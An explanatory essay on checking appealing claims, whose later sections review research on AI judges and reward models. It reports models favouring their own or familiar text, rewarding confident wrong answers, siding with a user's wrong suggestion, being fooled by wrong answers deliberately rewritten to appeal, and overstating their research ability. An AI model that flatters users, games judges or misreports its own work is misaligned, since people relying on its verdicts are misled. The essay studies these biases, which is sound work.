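A claim's appeal affects the rule most directly by changing the chance of error. If neat theories are right more often, and this one's neatness lowers the chance of error from 30% to 24%, the count is worth £1,200 instead of £1,500. So a pleasing claim would seem to need slightly less checking than a plain one. Any reason to check it more has to come from the harm it could do, or from what people did with it before it reached you.

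### How a good sign turns bad

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 claims are true and, again, that 40% of true claims and 30% of false ones are pleasing. People check 10% of the pleasing claims and 70% of the plain ones. Their checks reject 80% of the false claims they examine and none of the true ones, and people discard every rejected claim.

| | Pleasing claims | Plain claims |
|---|---|---|
| True | 80 | 120 |
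| False | 240 | 560 |
| Share true before checking | 25% | 17.6% |
| Share that people check | 10% | 70% |
| False claims they discard | 19 | 314 |
| False claims left | 221 | 246 |
| Share true among the survivors | 26.6% | 32.8% |

Before checking, appeal was evidence that a claim was true, with a likelihood ratio of 1.33. Among the claims that survived checking, the ratio is about 0.85, so appeal is now evidence against a claim. The ratio fell because people threw out more than half of the false plain claims and hardly any of the false pleasing ones, not because the pleasing claims got worse. If people check 10% of the pleasing claims, appeal becomes evidence against a claim once they check just over half of the plain ones.

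Now suppose someone hears one of the surviving claims and doesn't know its history. The claim is false 73% of the time if it is pleasing and 67% of the time if it is plain. The difference is small, but a further check is also more likely to find an error in a pleasing claim. If that check would miss the same errors as the earlier ones, it can find errors only in claims that nobody has examined. It would then find an error in 57% of the pleasing survivors and 37% of the plain ones.

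If someone knows that nobody has checked a set of claims, however, the plain ones should come first when the errors are equally harmful, because a check would expose an error in 66% of the plain claims and 60% of the pleasing ones. Uneven checking wasn't wasteful in this example, since the 508 checks people made left 467 false claims, and spreading the same number evenly would have left about 475.

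But the errors may not be equally harmful. If a pleasing falsehood does just 10% more harm than a plain one, an unexamined pleasing claim should be checked first. A pleasing falsehood could easily do that much more harm if people are more willing to repeat, fund or act on ideas they like.

### Do people test welcome conclusions less?

The 10% and 70% are only for illustration, but there is good evidence that people scrutinize conclusions less when they welcome them. Besides the experiment with the test strip that never changed colour, Ditto and Lopez asked people to judge a student's intelligence from cards that they turned over one at a time. The information was damning, and people could stop once they had reached a firm conclusion. According to Decision Science News, those who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked the student kept going, looking for something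 nice to say.

In the best-known experiment on this subject, described in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) showed people two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Guess and Coppock (2020) give the details. The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford students and chose 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty. For each study, the students read the result on a card, then a fuller description with criticisms of the method. They rated how well each study was done from −8 to 8. Supporters rated the study that favoured deterrence 3.1 points above the other, while opponents rated it 1.8 points below.

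After seeing only a study's result, both supporters and opponents of the death penalty reported moving towards whatever it had found. After reading the description and criticisms of the study, supporters reported becoming more favourable to the death penalty even when the study had found no deterrent effect, and opponents reported becoming less favourable even when it had found one. One would expect this if the students used the criticisms mainly against the study they disliked.

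Lord and colleagues concluded that mixed evidence drives opposing sides further apart. Guess and Coppock got very similar ratings when they repeated the experiment with 118 people online, but they reject Lord's conclusion because the original experiment had no control group. When they randomly gave people different amounts of evidence for or against deterrence, supporters and opponents both moved towards the evidence. Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao also questioned Lord's conclusion in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996). They found that people with moderate views sometimes became more extreme after seeing mixed evidence, but not often.

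The only part of the finding that matters for the 1,000 claims is that people examine some conclusions less carefully, and that part has held up better than the rest. Edwards and Smith (1996) described it as widely accepted that prior beliefs affect how closely people scrutinize information. *Seeing the same evidence differently* (2026) still calls it well established that people judge experts and their findings partly by whether they agree with them.

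Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, count it as an open question how researchers can tell whether a biased judgment comes from a wish or has another cause. In one of their examples, a coffee drinker hears that coffee is unhealthy. The drinker may resist the news because they enjoy coffee, or because being a coffee drinker is part of how they see themselves. But they may also have read ten earlier studies that found no harm, in which case their doubts are reasonable.

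Lord and colleagues selected students for what they already believed, which may differ from what they wished were true. None of these experiments varied how elegant a claim was or how easy it was to read. It is plausible that people also check elegant or easy-to-read claims less, especially if they stop inquiring once a claim feels clear, but the evidence is less direct.

### Is it unreasonable to check unevenly?

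Kelly thinks uneven checking is often reasonable. People usually study evidence they dislike harder than evidence they like, and many of the flaws they find are real. In one of Kelly's examples, Socrates argues to his friend Cebes that the soul is immortal. If Cebes rejects the argument just because he disbelieves the conclusion, he is being dogmatic. But if his disbelief makes him examine the argument closely and he finds that a word changes its meaning halfway through, he has a good reason to reject it. This is true even though he would never have found the flaw if he had liked the conclusion.

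Scientists do something similar when they spend more time on results their theories can't explain than on results that fit. Kelly sees nothing wrong with this, and it would be odd to ask an astronomer to study every planet that is where theory predicts as closely as one that isn't.

A belief can still seem better supported than it is because nobody looked for flaws in the evidence for it. Kelly compares this to hearing about Leopold from someone who passes on only the bad news. It is reasonable to think badly of Leopold until you learn that your informant has been leaving out the good news, and then you should reconsider. Similarly, people who learn that they scrutinize evidence unevenly should become less confident in the beliefs that have probably benefited from it.

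*Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) accepts Kelly's defence only for people whose minds are still open, meaning there is a real possibility that scrutinising the unwelcome evidence will lower their confidence. Otherwise their scrutiny is only a performance, and they are no better than the dogmatist who refuses to look. The condition is sensible but hard to apply to oneself, because people who are only performing also believe they have been fair.

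Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, goes further than Kelly and argues that uneven checking can be rational even for people who know they are doing it. Dorst compares looking for a flaw to looking for a word that fits some letters and gaps. If you find a word, you know there is one, but if you don't, you may have missed it, so you should change your mind only a little.

In Dorst's numerical example, a reader who is 25% confident that guns increase safety examines a study in favour. The study has a 50% chance of containing a flaw, and the reader would find half of such flaws. The reader's confidence should be 20% after finding a flaw, about 23% after missing one, and just under 27% if there was no flaw. The average is 24.2%, so the reader can expect the search to leave them slightly less confident on average. One search makes hardly any difference, but in Dorst's simulations, two groups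 that made many such searches ended up with very different levels of confidence if each was better at finding flaws in the other side's studies.

People who are better at finding flaws in claims they reject may keep checking those claims if they apply the decision rule to one claim at a time, because those checks are more likely to succeed. Dorst grants that someone choosing a lifetime policy would expect to be more accurate by checking both sides evenly, even though checking the unwelcome study looks best each time. It therefore makes sense to set aside some checks for pleasing claims in advance. It may also help to give those claims to someone who dislikes them, who is more likely to find what is wrong.

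### Best on every count

A conclusion can also be suspiciously pleasing because it removes a hard choice. In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016), Gregory Lewis imagines Oliver arguing that giving money to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor replies that she cares mainly about human welfare, Oliver says that giving to the opera is best for that too.

Lewis argues that the best option for one purpose is rarely the best for another, even when the two are correlated. People who run fast tend to throw far, but elite athletes have to choose which to train for, so the best runners and the best throwers are different people. Chance also matters. A fast serve helps in tennis, but many players serve nearly as fast as the fastest server, and one of them is probably better overall because the rest of their game is stronger.

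The more criteria there are, the less likely it is that one option is best on all of them. Lewis mentions the claim that a vegan diet is best for animals, the environment, health and taste. If the best diet for animals had an independent 50% chance of being best on each of the other three criteria, it would have a one in eight chance of being best on all four. It is much more plausible that a vegan diet is best for animals, generally good for the environment and health, and worse on taste.

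Eleanor has to consider how likely Oliver is to make his claim if it is false. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the opera is best for both the arts and welfare, in which case anyone who looked into it would say so. If an opera lover would say so half the time when it was false, hearing it from Oliver raises the chance to about 10%. If a person with no stake in the opera would make that mistake 2% of the time, hearing it from them raises the chance to 72%.

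Lewis wrote for effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, and thought many of them reasoned like Oliver. Someone who gives to charities that fight poverty may become convinced that the far future matters most, then decide that fighting poverty is the best way to help the far future. They point out that nobody knows how to help the far future directly, but nobody knows much about how fighting poverty affects it either, and the argument tends to end before anyone compares the two. Lewis admits that he has made such arguments about poverty, and that he doubts he decided to stay in medicine on the merits.

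A big change of mind that doesn't change what the person does is a warning sign. Eleanor can watch for this in herself more easily than she can prove that someone else is biased. For groups, Lewis suggests looking at which idea people met first. If those who came to the opera before thinking about welfare agree with Oliver far more often than those who thought about welfare first, at least one group is probably biased.

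Lewis stresses that Oliver could be biased and still be right, and lists cases where convergence is less surprising. If the only alternative to funding the opera were punching people in the face, funding the opera would be better on most counts. Two goals can also be so closely linked that one option is best for both, as when the fastest runner over 100 metres is also the fastest over 200. *Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism* argues that it wouldn't be surprising or suspicious if people who give great weight to the far future and people who don't ended up with the same priorities, though it doesn't claim that they will.

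A person may also defend a convenient conclusion because somebody asked them to. In a comment on Lewis's essay, the head of Giving What We Can, which many people associate with fighting poverty, described being deeply uncertain which cause was best but often having to argue for that cause in debates. Listeners may mistake this for rationalization, though the commenter also thought that people who keep defending one view can come to believe it.

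### When to make an extra check

A conclusion's appeal is a weak reason on its own to check it again. Several circumstances strengthen that reason, and each changes part of the decision rule.

An error does more harm when feedback is slow. A cook who oversalts a dish finds out at dinner, while someone with a mistaken theory about pensions may not find out until retirement. If an error costs £100 a week, an early check could save at most £200 when the error would otherwise come to light in two weeks, and £10,400 when it would take two years. People who seldom learn whether they were right also have little chance to learn how far to trust the feeling. This is one reason to be more careful with an aha about the plot of a novel than with one about an anagram, which can be checked immediately.

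A long search raises the chance of error. With one true and one false explanation, a pleasing one has a 57% chance of being true on the figures used above. With 20 explanations, only one of them true, an average of 5.7 false ones will be pleasing, compared with 0.4 true ones, so a pleasing one has about a 7% chance. Someone who hears only the chosen explanation may think the odds are much better. They could ask how many others were considered, and whether this one was chosen because it fit the evidence or because it was pleasing.

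Some sources benefit from being appealing whether or not they are right. Dorst suggests that while good arguments get repeated on their merits, bad ones get repeated because they sound good. In one example, someone argues that Jack must have been unarmed on a Monday because he always carries a gun at weekends. This sounds reasonable at first, but he may carry one on Mondays too, and an argument like this can spread widely before anyone notices the flaw. Lewis makes a related point about a friendly Christian apologist who explains why the evidence favours God. Even if every argument is persuasive, the listener should allow for the ones the apologist left out.

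A convenient result has probably had less checking than an inconvenient one. Suppose someone adding up their own expense claim makes ten mistakes, five that give too much and five that give too little. If they recheck only the totals that seem too low, and correct all of those, the five remaining mistakes will all be in their favour, even if they didn't cheat or notice what they were doing. An extra check matters most when the conclusion saves its author money, work or embarrassment, and when they would have kept looking if they had reached the opposite conclusion.

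Finally, the feeling may come from something unrelated to the claim, such as a rhyme, a slogan heard many times, or the pleasure of solving an anagram. The claim's appeal then doesn't make error less likely, but it may still make people less inclined to check. If 30% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones in the earlier example were pleasing, then after the same uneven checks, 21% of the pleasing claims that passed would be true, compared with 36% of the plain ones.

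These circumstances often occur together. A consultant who sells a simple theory of management may have chosen it from dozens because clients like it, and the clients may not find out for years whether it works. But a programmer who has an idea for fixing a bug can test it by running the program. Most such ideas need no extra scrutiny, even when they are pleasing, because the test is quick and programmers run it anyway.

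### Does extra scrutiny throw away good ideas?

People who are suspicious of appealing ideas will lose many true ones if they reject ideas for being appealing. In the example, rejecting all 320 pleasing claims would lose 80 of the 200 truths. Checking them instead would keep those 80 and leave only 48 false ones, so 62.5% of the remaining pleasing claims would be true.

Real checks reject some true claims. If they wrongly rejected one true claim in ten, people would lose 8 of the 80. Checks also take time, and a scientist who has to defend a new idea against every possible doubt in its first week may give up on it. The rule allows for this. Exploring an idea for a week is often easy and harmless, so the demanding checks can wait until someone is about to publish it, spend a lot of money or put people at risk.

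It also helps to keep the stakes from changing how probable you think a conclusion is. In Rigoli's model (*Bayes or Pascal?*, 2026), people unconsciously choose what to believe by weighing how probable it is against what they stand to gain or lose. In one example, the evidence gives a hypothesis only a 20% chance. Accepting it is worth 10 if it is true and 2 if it is false, so the expected value is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. If accepting the alternative is worth only 2, the person believes the hypothesis even though it is probably false. Rigoli is describing how people may reason, and says the debate about how much motives affect belief is far from settled. The decision rule also uses probabilities and stakes, but only to decide whether to check, so the probability stays at 20% until the check produces a result.

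Learning how a claim was checked in the past should sometimes lower confidence in it, even before any new check. Someone who assumed that people had spread their 508 checks evenly would put the chance that a surviving claim is true at 36% if it is pleasing and about 27% if it is plain. After learning how the checks were actually distributed, they should change these to about 27% and 33%. Confidence in the pleasing claim falls because checks were missing, and it should fall for the same reason in a plain claim that everybody had neglected.

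If people check every claim equally well, a claim's appeal is again evidence that it is true. Among claims that pass a check, 62.5% of the pleasing ones are true, compared with 52% of the plain ones.

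## Do AI systems favour pleasing answers over correct ones?

People now rely on AI language models to do much of their answer-checking. Pleasing falsehoods can survive when people check them less than plain ones. They would also survive if a model checked every answer but judged the pleasing ones more leniently.

A language model can have an aesthetic bias without feeling anything. The bias can mean that some feature of a text changes how often the model picks it when correctness stays the same. Suppose a model chooses between a right and a wrong answer and picks the right one 80 times in 100. Researchers then rewrite the wrong answers in a more confident tone, without correcting them, and the model makes 20 more errors because of the tone, picking the right answer only 60 times. A preference between two correct answers is less worrying, because there are good reasons to prefer the clearer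 one.

### Model judges and familiar text

A model judge is a language model that grades or compares answers. To compare two chatbots, a researcher can collect thousands of pairs of their answers and have a third model pick the better one in each pair. Judges often favour an answer because of its position in the pair, so careful researchers show them each pair in both orders.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025; first version 2024) tested whether language models favour their own writing when they judge answers. It used 33,000 dialogues from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between answers from two models. When people had preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed with them 94% of the time, but when they had preferred the other model's answer, it agreed only 42% of the time. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges. In one example,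 a user asked for a list of blue items. People preferred GPT-3.5's answer, which was just a list, but GPT-4 preferred its own, which began by explaining that it couldn't see the user's surroundings.

This measure exaggerates favouritism when one model usually writes the better answer, and people preferred GPT-4's answers in 88% of these pairs. Suppose GPT-4's answer really is better in 90 pairs out of 100, and people vote for the better answer 90% of the time. They will vote for the rival in 18 pairs, but its answer will be better in only 9 of those. A perfect judge would therefore disagree with half of those votes and score about 0.49. The same arithmetic can give a weak model a negative score even if it doesn't underrate its own answers, and three of the eight judges scored below zero.

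The paper's more influential idea concerns perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. A model gives a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word. After "John took his hat and", for example, GPT-3 gave "left" a probability of 31% and "coat" 13%, as Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) report in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*. The formula is

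perplexity = 2 to the power of the average of −log₂(probability of each word).

If a model assigned every word in a text a probability of 31%, the text's perplexity would be about 3.2, as if the model were choosing among roughly three equally likely words each time. At 13% per word, the perplexity would be 7.7. A model's own writing tends to have low perplexity for that model, because it generates text by choosing words to which it assigns high probability.

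Wataoka and colleagues sorted pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared AI judges' choices with people's votes. Most of the judges favoured the answer with lower perplexity, meaning the text was more predictable to them, and four of the six did so more strongly than people. When the difference in perplexity was the same, most judges were about as likely to choose another model's answer as their own. Their apparent preference for their own writing may therefore be a preference for familiar text. Some newer Llama models showed a similar pattern.

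Low perplexity resembles the processing fluency that makes a claim more believable to people, though it is a statistic, not a feeling. It may also carry some information about quality, since garbled answers tend to have high perplexity. Because people on Chatbot Arena vote for the answer they like, its data can't show whether judges overrate low perplexity at the expense of correctness. The researchers also couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the highest score, so they never tested their explanation on it.

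### English answers and Chinese answers

If perplexity fully explained judges' preferences, it should also explain why they favour some languages. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, January 2026) tested this using multiple-choice questions with known answers, in English and 14 other languages. Seven judges compared a correct answer in one language with a wrong answer in another. A judge favours English if it is right more often when the correct answer is the English one.

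When the question was in English, most of the AI judges tended to favour answers in English. When it was in another language, the judges differed. Aya-Expanse-32B still favoured English almost every time, while M-Prometheus-14B, which its developers built for judging in many languages, nearly always favoured the language of the question.

Zhou and colleagues then examined how the AI judge M-Prometheus-14B chose between English and Chinese answers. An answer's relative perplexity correlated with the judge's preference for it at about −0.3 to −0.4, so the judge tended to favour less surprising answers. Squaring those correlations shows that perplexity accounted for only about 9% to 16% of the variation in its preferences. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was also more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one, so something about the language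 mattered beyond how predictable the text was. These correlations come from a single judge, and perplexity may matter more or less in others.

Judges were also less accurate when both answers were in Swahili or Yoruba than when both were in English. The judges were probably just less proficient in those languages. Aesthetic bias doesn't explain the gap, because neither answer was in a better-known language than the other. For one judge whose results the paper breaks down by subject, the gap was smaller in science and mathematics than in the humanities and social sciences.

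### Sounding sure

Biases in a judge matter most when developers use its scores for training. A reward model is a language model that gives each answer a score, and developers train a chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The chatbot may therefore learn to produce whatever qualities the reward model scores too highly.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four recent and one older. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some answers to mathematics and general knowledge questions. When only the correct answer had this hedge, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

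Marking down hedged answers is partly defensible. People hedge more when they are unsure, so a hedge is some evidence that an answer is wrong, and a reward model could reasonably use it when it can't otherwise identify the right answer. But all five reward models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged. Both versions give the same answer, so the hedge doesn't help choose between them, and the hedged version is less misleading. Training a chatbot on these scores would reward it for sounding certain whether or not it was right.

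Fein and colleagues also added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and recorded which label each reward model preferred. A well-calibrated model would tend to prefer "high" on answers it had ranked correctly. This correlation was 0.35 for the best model and practically zero for the oldest.

The answer that pleases a chatbot's user is often the one they already believe. Researchers took questions for which reward models had ranked the answers correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. The old model had the highest rate, and a recent one was only slightly lower, at 58%.

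### The long and the short of it

Reward models have a reputation for scoring long answers too highly. To test this without changing correctness, Fein and colleagues collected wrong solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 184 words, and correct ones, averaging 171. They had a model pad the correct solutions to 477 words. A reward model without a length bias would score the correct solution above the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct one was padded.

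The older model did no better than chance at choosing the correct solution when the solutions were of similar length, but it often chose the correct one when that one was padded. Anyone who tested it only on problems with long correct solutions would have thought it understood mathematics. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes chose a short wrong solution over a long correct one. Their developers had chosen training data that discouraged favouring longer solutions, and they seem to have overcorrected.

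So a bias against a pleasing feature can also cause errors, and nobody can assume which way a given model is biased. Bias about the writing styles of particular models can also run in either direction. Fein and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to one language model compared with others, and found that this correlated with the reward at only about 0.1 on average. For individual pairs of models, the correlation reached 0.2 to 0.4, sometimes in favour of a familiar style and sometimes against it.

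### Dressing up the wrong answer

In *BIASSCOPE* (2026), Lai, Ou and colleagues automated the search for biases. One model rewrites wrong answers to add an appealing feature, and the researchers test whether a judge model then picks those answers more often. The judge also explains its mistakes, and its explanations suggest new features to try. The biases they found include a preference for answers that repeat a source's exact wording and a preference for new or unusual information, which is nearly the opposite of a preference for familiar text.

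The method found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven fairly small judges. On average, the rewritten answers raised the judges' error rates by 6.9 percentage points. The rise was largest in mathematics, at 11.1 points, even though the judges had made the fewest mistakes there before the answers were rewritten.

These figures are probably too high. Lai and colleagues counted a feature as a bias if it raised the error rate at all, and a feature with no effect would do that about half the time by chance. They then left every other feature out of the average.

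Length may also explain much of the effect. In a separate test with two judges, rewriting wrong answers raised the error rate by about 21 points, but the rewritten answers were about a third longer. When the researchers cut them to the length of the originals, the rise shrank to 2.2 points. Lai and colleagues take the remaining rise as evidence that length isn't the key factor. It seems more likely that length caused most of the rise, though cutting off the end of an answer also removes some of anything else the rewriting added.

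They also built a harder test from 620 pairs of answers by rewriting each wrong answer in ten ways. Four of five strong judges did no better than chance on it. GPT-4o picked the wrong answer 74.7% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing, while Doubao-Seed-1.6 did so only 20.4% of the time.

But the test uses items chosen to mislead, like the anagrams that experimenters arranged to look like "gardener". It contains only rewritten answers that had already fooled another judge, Qwen3-32B, in both orders. Of the 6,200 rewritten answers, 1,341 (22%) did so, and Qwen3-32B might have misjudged some of those even before the rewriting. The test shows that wrong answers can be made very attractive to strong judges, but the 74.7% figure is weak evidence of how often GPT-4o errs on ordinary answers.

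### What judges notice and what they value

AI judges could disagree because they assess an answer's qualities differently or because they give those qualities different weight. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated these two causes by having 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers overall and on 87 qualities, such as clarity, detail and correctness. The judges ranged from very small models to some of the largest.

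Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed 85.9% of the time about which answer had more of a given quality. In one example, 19 judges split 11 to 8 over two answers about exercising at home. All 19 found the same answer more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent opinion found the other more insightful, but the judges differed over how much insight mattered.

Cao and colleagues estimated how much weight each judge gave to different qualities of an answer by working out which qualities best predicted the judge's overall choices. Google's Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, and the later Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness. These weights describe patterns in the choices, and qualities that usually occur together are hard to separate, so the results don't prove that a judge would choose a kind wrong answer over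 a curt correct one.

The agreement was also weakest on correctness and factual accuracy, which matter most for catching errors. When judges chose different winners, they agreed 91.5% of the time about which answer was more harmful, but only 66.0% of the time about whose final answer was more correct and 64.2% about factual accuracy. Chance would give about 50%. Two judges may therefore agree that an answer is warm and detailed without being able to tell reliably whether it is right.

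A feature like length may also have no single correct weight. Longer answers tended to win in one of the collections Cao and colleagues used and to lose in another. A judge trained on the first would look biased when tested on the second.

### Does repetition work on models?

Repeating a claim makes it seem truer to people, and Griffin and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 shows the same effect. They asked 1,000 people to rate statements such as "London is closer to New York than to Rome", first on one quality, such as how interesting they were, and later on another. They then prompted GPT-3 to simulate another 1,000 participants. Both groups rated statements as truer if they had seen them before, but not as more interesting, important or cheerful.

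Bouleimen and colleagues tried a version of this with four newer models in September 2026. Each model played a social media user scrolling through five feeds of four posts, with one post appearing in every feed. The model then rated that post and three new ones on a scale from 1 to 7. The experiment produced 336,000 ratings. The table shows how much higher the models rated repeated posts than new ones.

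| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma has a genuine illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings. They think Qwen rated familiar posts more highly in general, because its importance ratings rose even more than its truth ratings. In GPT-5-nano, repetition had no reliable effect on truth ratings and lowered ratings of how interesting the posts were.

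Gemma and Qwen do differ, but the difference is easy to overstate. Repetition also made Gemma rate posts as more important and more cheerful. Both models rated false posts about one point higher for truth after repetition, so the difference would matter little to someone relying on them to spot falsehoods.

For Gemma, the gain was largest for the least believable posts. The researchers summarized each model's ratings with an equation, and at the higher of the two randomness settings it was roughly

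rating when repeated = rating when new + 0.87 − 0.37 × (rating when new − 4).

Repetition would therefore raise Gemma's rating of a post from 2 to about 3.6, but from 6 to only about 6.1. By comparison, in one of the experiments with people, repetition had a smaller effect on absurd statements than on true ones.

The 336,000 ratings also represent fewer independent tests. The researchers ran every version three times and got practically identical results, and changing the randomness setting made almost no difference. Counting these repeats only once leaves about 64,000 ratings. The other posts in the feed, which the researchers picked at random, accounted for about as much of the variation as the statement itself.

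In both experiments, the models were imitating people, as researchers who simulate social media want them to. A model that plays a gullible user well isn't necessarily gullible when someone asks it to check a fact. The repeated post was also still in the model's input when it gave its rating, whereas people in the classic experiments had to remember statements for weeks.

### "Wait, let's re-evaluate"

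Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they answer. The developers of one such model, DeepSeek-R1, used the term "aha moment" for places where it wrote something like "Wait... let's re-evaluate" and then changed course. When people have an aha moment, it is some evidence that their answer is right. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked whether the same is true when models change course.

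They trained three models with up to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and saved versions of each during training. They defined a saved version as having an aha moment on a problem if every earlier version usually failed that problem, the earlier versions rarely changed course on it, and this version was right more often when it changed course than on average. Because this definition requires success, it excludes false insights. Psychologists created a similar difficulty when they designed puzzles to give people an aha moment on finding the right answer.

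The more useful results cover all changes of course, right or wrong, which the paper calls reasoning shifts. The researchers collected over a million written-out solutions to cryptic crossword clues, mathematics problems and Rush Hour puzzles, in which the solver slides cars around to free one of them. GPT-4o, whose judgements agreed well with those of human raters, found shifts in about 6.3% of the solutions.

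| Model and task | Solutions with a shift | Correct without a shift | Correct with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

The paper also reports that 2.57% of all the smallest model's solutions with a shift were correct, compared with 16.44% of those without. That comparison is misleading because more than four in five of the model's shifts occurred in Rush Hour puzzles, which it almost never solved, with or without a shift.

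The results for mathematics are more convincing. For the smallest model, a shift was only about a third as common in correct solutions as in wrong ones, so a shift was a reason to doubt the answer. This is partly because models change course more on hard problems, but shifts still went with lower accuracy when the researchers compared solutions to the same problem. When they made the same comparison for the crosswords, the advantage of solutions with a shift could have been due to chance.

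GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which are much larger, also seemed to do worse on mathematics after a shift. The result for DeepSeek-R1 is uncertain because the paper gives conflicting figures for how often it shifted, from almost never to about 5% of the time.

A shift may well be a symptom of trouble rather than its cause. Someone who crosses out a page of algebra is probably having difficulty, but crossing it out doesn't necessarily make things worse.

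### Reconsidering on request

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also made the smallest model think again. After its first attempt, they ran it a second time with the words "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, a gain of 8.41 points. It rose by less than half a point on the crosswords and hardly at all on Rush Hour.

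The gain was 8.41 points across all attempts at these problems, but it was larger when the model had been most uncertain, meaning it had spread its probability over many possible next words. Even then, the model's own changes of course didn't reliably help. The prompt to reconsider also told the model to work step by step, which can help by itself. Without a test of a prompt that gave only the step-by-step instruction, it is hard to know how much of the gain came from "Wait".

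The instruction corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. About two-thirds of the first answers were wrong, so it corrected roughly 23% of the wrong answers and spoiled roughly 23% of the right ones. At those rates, a model that started out right 80% of the time would fall to 66%. A better model would presumably be better at selecting which answers to keep, but the example shows why it makes sense to ask for a second look mainly when the first answer is doubtful.

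An earlier study, *Understanding Aha Moments* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), was more favourable to aha moments. It compared models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 with ordinary models of similar size. One task was to combine a few numbers to reach a target, for example using 2, 26 and 38 to make 90 (2 × 26 + 38). The models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 wrote "Wait" and "Hmm" much more often, and they appropriately became less certain as these problems got harder.

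Yang and colleagues also argue that this kind of reflection protects models from "reasoning collapse", in which they mix languages or repeat themselves until they run out of space. But the two groups of models differed in much of their training, so the reflective words may have done little to prevent collapse. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, the reflective models became more certain as the puzzles got harder, perhaps because they spent more of their text restating the clues.

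The two studies can both be right. A model that often reflects can be better than one that doesn't, even if the solutions in which it changes course are its worst, just as a hospital can improve people's health although its patients are sicker than average.

### Frontier models at work

Most of these experiments used models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026. For the strongest current models, some of the best evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI systems on its own work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The two best performers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026).

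The next round included their successors. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

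Models that rely on a first attempt resemble people who stop inquiring because an idea feels clear, though the models' first attempts may not have had any special appeal. A model may stop because its training rewarded finishing, or because it can't reliably judge whether a second attempt would be better. Showing an aesthetic bias would require evidence that models stop sooner after a neat first attempt than after an equally good but clumsy one.

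Stopping early hurts research because the first idea is seldom the best. In another Epoch test, frontier models had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised and the models had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempts achieved at most 15% of the human method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. Owen and Bye warn in the subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise". The test has so far used only one human method for comparison, so the percentage could change a good deal with another.

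At least two things could explain why the models prefer their own output. They may favour familiar text, as Wataoka and colleagues proposed for earlier judges. Or they may not recognise what makes the human work better, in which case they would leave it out of their own work and not notice its absence when judging. Epoch's staff know what they want from a report, so house style may also explain a little of the difference.

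Researchers could separate these explanations by having a model rewrite the human work in its own style, keeping the content the same, and then judge again. If it now chose the human work, the style had counted against that work the first time. If it still chose its own, it probably couldn't recognise what its own work lacked.

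## Does fluent AI output make people overconfident?

Epoch's staff could see where the models' research fell short because they do the same work themselves. Most people who ask a chatbot a question can't check the answer that way and have to judge it from the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, January 2025) measured how well people do this.

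Researchers can use the probability a model assigns to its answer as a measure of its confidence, but users normally see only the words. In the experiments, 301 people in the United States each read 40 answers and estimated the probability that each was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions on subjects such as physics and history, and a small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions.

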